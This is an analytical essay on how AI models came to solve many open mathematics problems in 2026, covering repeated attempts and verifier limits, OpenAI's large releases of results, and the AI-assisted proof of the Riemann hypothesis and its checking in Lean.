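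If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, rises as the model works, the model can need far fewer attempts. Suppose p starts at one in a million and doubles after every thousand attempts. The chance of at least one success reaches 64 percent after 10,000 attempts, whereas it would take about a million if p stayed constant. The model is becoming more capable at that one problem, so the extra attempts only partly replace capability.

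The method needs a score that shows which failed attempts are better than others. Bounds and programs can be scored this way, because one bound can be slightly tighter than another and one program slightly faster. A proof checker that only accepts or rejects complete proofs gives every failed attempt the same score, so the model can't learn from them, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Later work has reduced the compute needed for training. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), only a small model that suggests changes of strategy keeps learning, and the larger model that writes the solutions is left unchanged.

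### What the verifier has to do

Repetition is useful only if something can find the successful attempt among the failures. Lean can pick out one correct proof in a million because it doesn't accept invalid ones. Most tests aren't that good. If a test passes every right answer but also passes a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of passing answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

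If an attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of being right (p) and the verifier passes 1 percent of wrong answers (f), about 10,000 wrong answers pass for every right one. More attempts don't change that ratio, but a model that raises p tenfold cuts it to about 1,000 to one. An imperfect verifier therefore limits how far extra attempts can replace a more capable model, whereas with a perfect verifier they can do so given enough compute.

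Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in programming. They let models try again until a program passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked that program against a much larger hidden set. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Even with unlimited attempts, some weak models couldn't have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. When a wrong program did harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard ones, where a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

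Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts without an automatic verifier. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem on a set of mathematics problems, the share it solved at least once rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But the share for which the best selection methods chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. Those methods used majority votes and a model that scores answers. A majority vote can't find a right answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, and a scoring model can favor wrong ones. In Snell's experiments, searching harder worsened results on easy questions because it found solutions that scored well but were wrong, including some padded with repetitive steps.

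Running several tests in a row can help filter out wrong answers. If three tests each pass 1 percent of wrong answers and their mistakes are unrelated, one wrong answer in a million passes all three. In practice, a wrong answer that passes one test will often pass the next for the same reason.

Even Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given, which may not match the intended theorem. Moalla and colleagues' system produced a short disproof of a statement meant to be the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about the shape of spaces that mathematicians proved two decades ago, because the formal version had left out a condition. Wrong proofs are even harder to filter out when they are written in ordinary language. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that when Google DeepMind graded 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems, only 6.5 percent were meaningfully correct.

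A test can also be accurate but slow. Suppose each test takes a year and a laboratory can run ten at a time. If p is 1 percent, the 100 tests needed for a 63 percent chance of success take ten years, and extra computing doesn't shorten them. A model that raises p to 10 percent needs only about ten tests for a similar chance, which take one year. Screening drug candidates with a faster test first helps only if that test is accurate enough.

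## How many open mathematical problems fell as models improved?

Any effect of more capable models should show up in mathematics well before medicine, because a computer can check a formal proof in hours, while a drug trial takes years. In the summer of 2025, the best models were solving competition problems set for schoolchildren. By December 2026, after six months of AI results, about a third of the open problems mathematicians mention most had solutions.

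### From contest problems to famous conjectures

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the tipping point to July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians who had dismissed AI as too error-prone began trying it. But Olympiad problems have known solutions, which the strongest teenagers find in a few hours.

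Researchers next tried AI on some of Paul Erdős's less famous problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers celebrated the first results, GPT-5's solutions to several of the problems, but the model had only found papers in which people had already solved them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Quanta Magazine (2026) counts 111 problems that went from "open" to "solved" on the site between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had also solved some of these years earlier.

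Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* tracks the list's later history. Since Willems's first snapshot, the number of resolved problems has risen from 352 to 576. The number of unresolved problems also rose, from 640 to 645, because the list kept growing. These figures don't show how many of the solutions came from AI.

In January 2026, Daniel Litt still put models at "about the level of a contest problem". *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) calls that view obsolete by May. An early sign of the change came in February with First Proof, a challenge in which eleven mathematicians posed ten research problems and kept their solutions private. An internal OpenAI model probably solved at least five, and public models solved two, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that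 at least a couple of the ten had been open for years before their authors solved them.

In May another internal OpenAI model settled a question Erdős asked in 1946: among n points in a plane, how many pairs can lie exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. The model disproved this by finding arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as $n^{1+\delta}$, for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI said this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specially for mathematics.

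Then, in July, Levent Alpöge announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point in a space to another point. It holds that if such a map changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, another polynomial map reverses it. A map that meets the volume condition but sends two different points to the same place would disprove it. Such a map is very hard to find but takes only routine algebra to check. Mathematicians had verified this one by the next morning, Fortune (2026) reports.

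On August 1 OpenAI released ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. In one, the model proved that some groups aren't sofic, which settled whether every group is. Sofic groups are, roughly, those that rearrangements of finite sets can approximate as closely as you like. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. The model also wrote a Lean proof of every result, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that none of them contains an unproved step.

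The $2,000 doesn't include developing the model or failed attempts at other problems. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success, but hadn't spent much on each (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). OpenAI released a version of the model to the public about five weeks later as GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

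### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of its Millennium Prize problems, one of which asks roughly whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that it doesn't always stay smooth. Under a smooth outside force, a vortex can form and intensify until the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

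About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. Writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* reports an estimate of at least $10 million for the computing and electricity. A few mathematicians coordinated the work but didn't contribute to the mathematics.

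Brown had said in August that OpenAI could push test-time compute much further, and for this proof it did. But OpenAI had also changed the model. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the new one on August 28, eleven days before announcing the proof. So we can't tell from this result whether 10,000 copies of the August model could have done the same.

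By September 21 the new model had also resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems.

### The release of October 6

On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 math papers generated by an unreleased model and sorted them into 372 families. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Mowshowitz quotes the prompt's instruction that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution."

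*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the fullest breakdown. It reports some of these figures as percentages, which the table converts to approximate numbers.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed | about 4,000 | |
| Families of results | 372 | 9.3% of problems posed |
| Fully solved | about 234 | 63% of families |
| Only special cases solved | about 100 | 27% of families |
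| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% of families |
| Complete Lean proof by October 10 | about 156 | 42% of families |
| Prompt published | 10 | 3% of families |

The model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate method is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. The model also found a faster way to multiply two large matrices, which are tables of numbers. For n-by-n matrices, the new method takes about $n^{2.25}$ operations, compared with about $n^{2.37}$ for the best earlier method. In November OpenAI followed this with a proof that no method can improve on the exponent 2.25, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

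An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at 100 to 1,000 dollars. About eleven problems were attempted for every family of results. If each failure cost as much as a success, each success cost around 1,100 to 11,000 dollars with failures included, and more if the model spent longer on problems it couldn't solve. Even so, Navier–Stokes cost at least 900 times as much. Some problems therefore needed much more test-time compute than others, even for what appears to be the same model.

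Counts of the Lean proofs differ. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), a reprint from The Economist, gives 127 problems with Lean code. Leech and colleagues' 42 percent comes to about 156, and Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) puts the number at about 300. OpenAI kept adding Lean proofs after the release, which may explain why the later counts are higher.

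Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers for errors less than 24 hours after their release. None of the three had a Lean proof. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. An error can affect more than one paper, because some results depend on others. For example, the model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release.

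### What the missing failures could tell us

The model had some success with about 9 percent of the problems, but OpenAI hasn't said which ones it failed to solve. So we don't know how its chance of success changed with difficulty, and the argument about capability depends on that.

Ninety of the solved problems appear on ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). If OpenAI posed all 500, the model got results on 18 percent of them, compared with about 8 percent of the remaining 3,500. The higher rate on the list would be surprising if the most important problems are also the hardest. If OpenAI posed only 150 of the 500, the success rate on them was 60 percent, and how those 150 were chosen would matter a great deal. The list is also a weak measure of difficulty, because language models ranked the problems by importance, comparing them in pairs.

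Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45 percent. The company presumably used different problems or a different procedure then, since the model is unlikely to have become five times worse. Henry Wilton, a mathematician who works on several of the solved problems, complains in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI hasn't explained how it selected problems. Without that explanation, we can't tell whether 9 percent is typical for open problems or specific to a particularly promising set.

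Some doubt also remains about how much work went into each solution. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat claims about solving problems with a single agent as unverified until others can use the model. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the model found it in three hours.

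Epoch AI (2026) avoids much of this with FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved problems chosen in advance. Models work on them without internet access, and Epoch counts every failure. The set is much smaller than OpenAI's, but it lets readers compare two models on the same problems.

### How long conjectures used to stay open

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and then looked up when each was resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

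These numbers can be turned into a half-life, the time in which half of a set of problems would be solved if each had a constant chance of being solved per year. If a share s is solved in t years, the half-life is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{t \,\ln 2}{-\ln(1-s)}$$

With s at 0.32 and t at half a year, the half-life is about 11 months. Fewer than 32 problems fell in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, so the half-life then was more than 61 years, assuming there were about 100 such problems at the start. The new rate may not last. The problems still open may be harder, though the models trying them will also be better.

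Older data also suggest that famous conjectures lasted a long time. Of the 144 conjectures with known dates on Wikipedia's list, mathematicians had solved 60 by January 2012, and 84 were still open. Averaging how long the 60 took would make conjectures look easier than they are, because it leaves out the unsolved ones.

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* warns of other biases in such lists. People may remember an old conjecture because somebody solved it, which makes conjectures look easier, or because it was especially hard, which makes them look harder. djbinder's ranking also measures attention, so it provides little information about the thousands of problems that almost no one mentions. But a bias in which problems people remember can't easily explain why so many of those problems were resolved in the same six months.

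djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A counterexample such as the one to the Jacobian conjecture might come from searching through many candidates, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues' figure of 21 percent for the October release is almost the same, although the two counts probably overlap. Either way, AI hasn't relied on counterexamples more than people have.

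### Did many problems cross a threshold at once?

OpenAI began training a model on August 28 and less than six weeks later published results on 372 sets of problems. The model may have crossed a threshold that earlier ones hadn't reached, but the results may also reflect how many problems it was given. OpenAI asked it about 4,000 problems at once, and nobody seems to have tried a similar list on the earlier models.

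Given the success curve, a fairly ordinary improvement could look like a threshold. Suppose all 4,000 problems are equally hard and the new model has a 9.3 percent chance with each. A model 2.3 units less capable has a tenth of the odds, so it would get results on about 1 percent, or 41 problems. If some problems are much easier than others, the older model would probably do better, because it could already solve the easy ones. Models gained 2.3 units about every eight months on FrontierMath, so a model from early 2026 might have solved dozens of these problems if someone had asked it to try.

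After OpenAI announced its August results, people got two models that were already public, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, to prove in ordinary chats that non-sofic groups exist. Mowshowitz concludes that there was an "overhang" of proofs that models could already produce but nobody had asked for. After the October release, a user called Sauers said that agents running public models had solved some of its problems before it came out. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had twice seen GPT-5.6 Pro solve a problem at the first attempt after he had spent considerable time on it.

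The non-sofic groups are weaker evidence than they look. Anyone who tried the problem after August 1 knew that it had a solution and which way the answer went, so they had no reason to try to prove the opposite. They also had good reason to keep trying, because they knew a model had succeeded. This was also one of ten problems, and people who tried the other nine and failed had less reason to post about it.

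However, Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, had asked ChatGPT many times about a well-known question on Thompson's group F without success before OpenAI's new model answered it. Wu wondered whether the earlier attempts failed because the model was older or because it used too few tokens, and we can't tell from the outside. FrontierMath Erdős gives a fairer comparison because every model had the same budget, and only the newest model solved any problems.

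So the recent rise in solved problems is probably partly because models improved and partly because people finally asked them to try. The clean way to separate these causes would be to give an older model the same 4,000 problems, with the same budget and no internet access.

More obscure problems may have stayed open mostly because nobody had asked AI to solve them. On November 26 an 18-year-old engineering student in France launched Left to Solve, a website where anybody can set their own AI agent to work on open problems. By the following Monday it listed 2,616 problems as solved, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Many came from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and some of the proofs were of known results or of statements mistranslated into Lean. Still, public models had been able to solve many of these problems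 for some time before anyone asked them to. Terence Tao had predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile.

### Were these problems unusually suited to AI?

One objection is that AI companies announce solutions only to the problems that suit their models. This is hard to rule out without a record of the failures, and the solved problems were all stated precisely before the model attempted them. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are good. The October release is little evidence that a model can do that.

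But many specialists found that OpenAI had solved the important problems in their fields, not only convenient ones. Wu thought the list contained almost all the major open problems in group theory, with exceptions such as the Whitehead conjecture. According to Daily Maverick, Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, wrote that the release included solutions to every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. These reactions came in the first days, and specialists whose problems remained unsolved had less reason to write. Still, the reactions make it unlikely that the model succeeded only in a few obscure areas of mathematics.

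### Whose ideas were they?

Another objection is that the models depend heavily on human work. Roman Sauer's favourite trick for problems about geometric spaces was to replace the space with an object from ergodic theory, a quite different field. It had worked in a paper he wrote with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert later extended. Sauer found the trick and the papers in two of OpenAI's solutions to seemingly unrelated problems.

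Sauer called those solutions "deeply creative", and human mathematicians reuse tricks too. Reusing tricks is much like Cunningham's interpolation, which relies on somebody having come up with the pieces. Not all the solutions seem to rely on existing pieces. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, found that its proof uses a completely new and bizarre code, unlike the ones researchers had tried.

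The dispute over Navier–Stokes is about recent, unpublished ideas. Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Alpöge, and he says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about the work, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). OpenAI denies having seen their work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months couldn't have influenced the model.

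OpenAI says it tried its model on the Millennium Prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Even if no mathematics leaked, the rumour was useful because it made an attempt costing millions of dollars look much more likely to succeed. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can blow up without any outside force. Tao discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

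If people supplied the main idea for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, it is better evidence that agents can carry out a long, difficult plan than that they can think of one. This doubt applies less to hundreds of results that each came from one short prompt. In its own collection of open problems, Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the AI clearly contributed the core ideas. It refused to count one solution because the authors couldn't separate their reasoning from the model's.

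### Proofs that people don't yet understand

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists argued in an open letter that using open problems to test models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues later signed the letter. Jordana Cepelewicz of Quanta Magazine made a similar point about the October release in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026). She said mathematicians choose problems partly because the struggle to solve them leads to new tools and ideas, and AI models "just skip to the end".

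The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the release, that almost no human had understood any of the proofs. The way the papers are written makes them harder to understand. Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it relied on earlier results without explaining why they applied. She had to ask Astra for two basic claims of the argument, which it put together from different parts of the paper. Lean had already confirmed that the proof was correct, but she still needed an explanation of it.

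The Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson thinks this objection is untenable, because open problems are there for anyone to solve. But Aaronson also wants to keep human understanding central, and expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could find many uses for them, some practical.

People can learn from an AI proof. A week after the unit distance result, human researchers adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture, and OpenAI lists five papers that build on the work. But that single result had a whole field's attention, and in October there were 722 papers at once. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who advises OpenAI and also signed the letter, says a problem's real importance depends on the new lines of research it opens and what its proof reveals about other problems.

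None of this matters much for the narrower question of what AI can solve, because a correct proof of the Unique Games Conjecture settles it whether or not anyone enjoys reading the paper. Understanding matters more if people hope to use these results elsewhere, and Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of them. One paper broke a decades-old speed limit for multiplying whole numbers, but even for numbers with a million digits, the improvement in its formula is around one part in a trillion.

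## How was the Riemann hypothesis proved, and how much more capability did it take?

Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 and failed. It succeeded in mid-November, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Between the two attempts, OpenAI published a weaker version of the result. Few hard problems have such a well-dated record of failure followed by success, but the two attempts differed in much more than the model, so the record gives only a rough idea of how much capability the proof required.

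### The August attempt

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude came up with 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model with their own tasks. Two subagents developed the main ideas and 13 gave them suggestions. Another 30 looked for new ideas but found none, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The whole effort used 31 million output tokens. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going".

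Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the minimum share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. It combined a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with recent work that made an older technique usable without assuming the hypothesis. Claude put all the zeros into a single algebraic expression, in which zeros on the line contribute positive parts and zeros off it contribute negative ones. An inequality based on two averages calculated from the primes then gives the new minimum.

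Mathematicians could perhaps have reached this bound 26 years before Claude did. Ye (2026) raises the possibility in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, which reaches essentially the same bound by combining Bombieri's paper with one by Murty and Zaharescu. If so, people had the ability but had not made the right attempt.

The new bound was still a long way from a proof. Even a share of 100 percent wouldn't be enough, because there are infinitely many zeros and the exceptions could be too rare to affect the percentage. Square numbers, for example, make up 10 percent of the numbers up to 100 and 0.1 percent of those up to a million, and their share keeps falling toward zero although they never run out. Anthropic didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve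 math’s hardest problem*, saw "no pathway" from them to the full hypothesis.

### OpenAI's zero-free strip

OpenAI's October 6 release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that for some fixed number B below 1, the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than B. The zero-free strip between B and 1 has the same width at every height, whereas mathematicians had previously found only zero-free regions that get narrower higher up.

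OpenAI's model proved the statement with B equal to 7/8, for the zeta function and for a large family of related functions. Zeros off the critical line come in mirror-image pairs, so there are also none with a real part below 1/8, and all the nontrivial zeros satisfy

$$\frac{1}{8} \le \operatorname{Re}(s) \le \frac{7}{8}$$

A limit of 7/8 allows an error of around $10^{21}$ in the estimated number of primes below $10^{24}$, while the full hypothesis allows only about $10^{12}$. Both figures ignore factors that grow more slowly.

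In August, Claude had shown that at least two thirds of the zeros are on the line, but the others could have been anywhere in the strip. OpenAI's theorem applies to every zero but doesn't prove that any of them are on the line.

In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, said he had never expected to see the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime. He said the proof used many ideas people had already toyed with but hadn't put together.

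Others quickly tried to extend the method. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowered the boundary slightly with help from OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) then reached 0.8748867, starting from 0.875. The full hypothesis requires 0.5, so these refinements covered about 0.03 percent of the remaining distance, and small adjustments to OpenAI's argument were clearly not going to cover the rest.

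### Alpöge's approach

On November 20, Alpöge posted a four-page note and a 17.4-million-line proof in Lean. The Lean proof also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions. Keating considers the generalised hypothesis "vastly more important".

The note describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969, a more elementary way to prove results like Weil's from around 1940. For Weil's curves over finite fields, the problem comes down to counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov's idea was to build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero with high multiplicity. For example, $(x-3)^2$ is zero at 3 with multiplicity 2, because the factor appears twice. A polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere has at most d zeros, counted with multiplicity. If it's zero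 with multiplicity at least m at each of N solutions, then

$$N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

A polynomial of degree 1,000 with multiplicity 10 at every solution therefore shows that there are at most 100 solutions.

You can check multiplicity by taking derivatives. For example, $(x-3)^2$ and its derivative, $2(x-3)$, are both zero at 3, so 3 is a repeated root. But the original hypothesis is about whole numbers, and Alpöge compares finding multiplicity in that setting to "differentiating whole numbers", which makes no sense in ordinary calculus.

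Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift imitates some multiplicity. In the passage of the note that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting how long the chain should be. For the weighted count of primes up to X, it should have about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or a million if X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

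Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the proof connects prime numbers with elliptic curves, and one of its central ideas is to build objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For example, a whole number divisible by $3^{20}$ is either zero or at least about 3.5 billion in size, so if you can show that it's smaller than 3 billion, it must be zero. Divisibility seems to play the role here that multiplicity played for Stepanov, and the conflict eventually leads to bounds with the exponent ½.

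### Who did what

Alpöge says he planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and found the right analogous situation for the real problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from October 6 to November 16. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the breakthrough came on November 15 and the generalised hypothesis followed a day later.

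This account is hard to check because Alpöge hasn't published his prompts or said how much computing he used, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out. He also admits that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out. His description of them relies on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. These gaps make it harder to tell how much of the proof was Claude's idea, though they don't put the proof itself in doubt.

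OpenAI may have contributed too. Mowshowitz says the first entry in the timeline is a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced on October 6. But Keating's first impression was that Alpöge's proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. Both could be right if Alpöge took one technique from the October release and did not use the rest of the quasi-Riemann argument.

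### Checking 17 million lines

No person could read the whole proof, so people had to rule out bugs in Lean, a misstated theorem, and hidden assumptions in the code.

To guard against bugs, people ran the proof through several independently written checkers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files. A checker called nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, reached a computing limit on five files but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Mint reports that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

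Sutherland also confirmed that the theorem is the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Mathlib, Lean's main library, so Alpöge hadn't written a convenient definition of his own. The proof is correct and relies only on the three axioms that Lean proofs normally use, none of which assumes anything about the zeta function.

The code's length makes the mathematics look harder than it was. Alpöge wrote in his note that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said that this number was a joke and that the code contained a lot of junk, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) and other outlets reported. On November 25 Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a version he had produced with colleagues and Claude. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original.

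ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that an outside project had tried to shorten the proof by deleting unused code and could remove only about 8 percent. Sernau's group instead expanded all the definitions into one long argument, simplified it, and packed it up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The outside project also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the original code. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, including a lot of established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean.

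Like Sernau, one user was shortening the proof, and had rewritten about 70 percent of it in 35,000 lines with GPT-6.2 Sol, a public OpenAI model, on a $100 subscription. If that's accurate, rewriting the proof took far less capability than finding it, because the user could start from an argument that already worked.

### A proof without AI

Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had been working on the hypothesis for almost twelve years without AI. He released an unfinished 940-page manuscript on the same day as Alpöge. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, had been checking it for months, and the two had planned to spend another year fixing errors before sending it to experts, according to inSüdthüringen's *Einen Tag nach Börsengang*.

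In a New York Times article reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Conrad says the proof is credible, has no major gaps, and takes a completely different approach from Alpöge's. Masullo says it isn't fit to submit. Nobody has checked it in Lean, so it could still fail, and long attempted proofs of the Riemann hypothesis have usually failed.

If Masullo's proof holds up, one very persistent person could prove the hypothesis. Claude's advantage would then have been speed, since it took about six weeks and Masullo took twelve years, roughly a hundred times as long. That comparison is a bit unfair to Masullo, because Alpöge had been preparing for years. In 2014, just after graduating from Harvard, he told a television interviewer that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis.

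### How much better did the model have to be?

Anthropic announced the August result 97 days before Alpöge's breakthrough. A lot changed in between:

| | August | October to November |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased research version of Claude | Version not disclosed |
| Computing | 31 million output tokens | Not disclosed |
| Time | Two sessions, the second a day and a half long | About six weeks |
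| Human guidance | Encouragement from a non-mathematician | A number theorist chose the approach |
| Earlier results to build on | Published mathematics up to August | Also OpenAI's October release |

At the pace of FrontierMath scores, models gain roughly one unit on the success curve in 97 days, which multiplies the odds of solving a problem by 2.7. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, in line with METR's estimate, they gained two units in that time, which multiplies the odds by 7.4. If the August model had a one in a thousand chance of proving the hypothesis, a model two units better would still have had less than a one in a hundred chance.

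If better models alone raised the chance to 50 percent by November, the August model must already have had a 12 to 27 percent chance. Claude's failure doesn't rule that out, even though it sounds far too high for a problem nobody had solved since 1859. With a 12 percent chance per session, two sessions would both fail 77 percent of the time.

The 650 failed ideas are much weaker evidence of a low success rate than 650 independent failures would be. Independent failures would make a rate above about 0.5 percent per idea unlikely, but these ideas all came from the same model in the same session and probably shared the same blind spots.

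The amount of computing probably increased a lot too. If a line of Lean takes ten tokens on average, writing the final code alone took about 174 million tokens, between five and six times as many as Claude used in August. That doesn't include tokens spent on any ideas that failed.

Alpöge's guidance may have mattered more than either. He had already directed Claude on other research that year. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists, for example, a 108-page geometry manuscript that an internal version of Claude produced under his direction. In August, by contrast, Claude had to choose its own direction. A list of dead ends that Anthropic published with the August result includes a "theta tower", marked "no escape". Claude was trying to use it for something different from the November proof, but the entry suggests that the model knew about some of the relevant tools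 and hadn't found the right use for them.

On the success curve, a better model raises the capability c, while good guidance and useful earlier results lower the difficulty d. The chance of success depends only on the gap between c and d, so we can't tell from a single success which of the two changed. Anthropic could find out more by giving the August model Alpöge's plan and the same computing budget, or by giving the November model only Sumner's encouragement.

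The proof took at most as much extra capability as Anthropic's models gained between August and November, perhaps one or two units if they kept to the trend. It may have taken none, if the August model could have found the proof with a number theorist guiding it for six weeks. That limit would be higher if Alpöge used an internal model that had improved much faster than the trend, and his announcement didn't name the version, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

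### What people had expected

Almost everyone had expected a proof to take much longer. A week before it came out, the median forecast on Metaculus was 2035, and in July it had still been in the 2040s. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that an AI or a person would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated".

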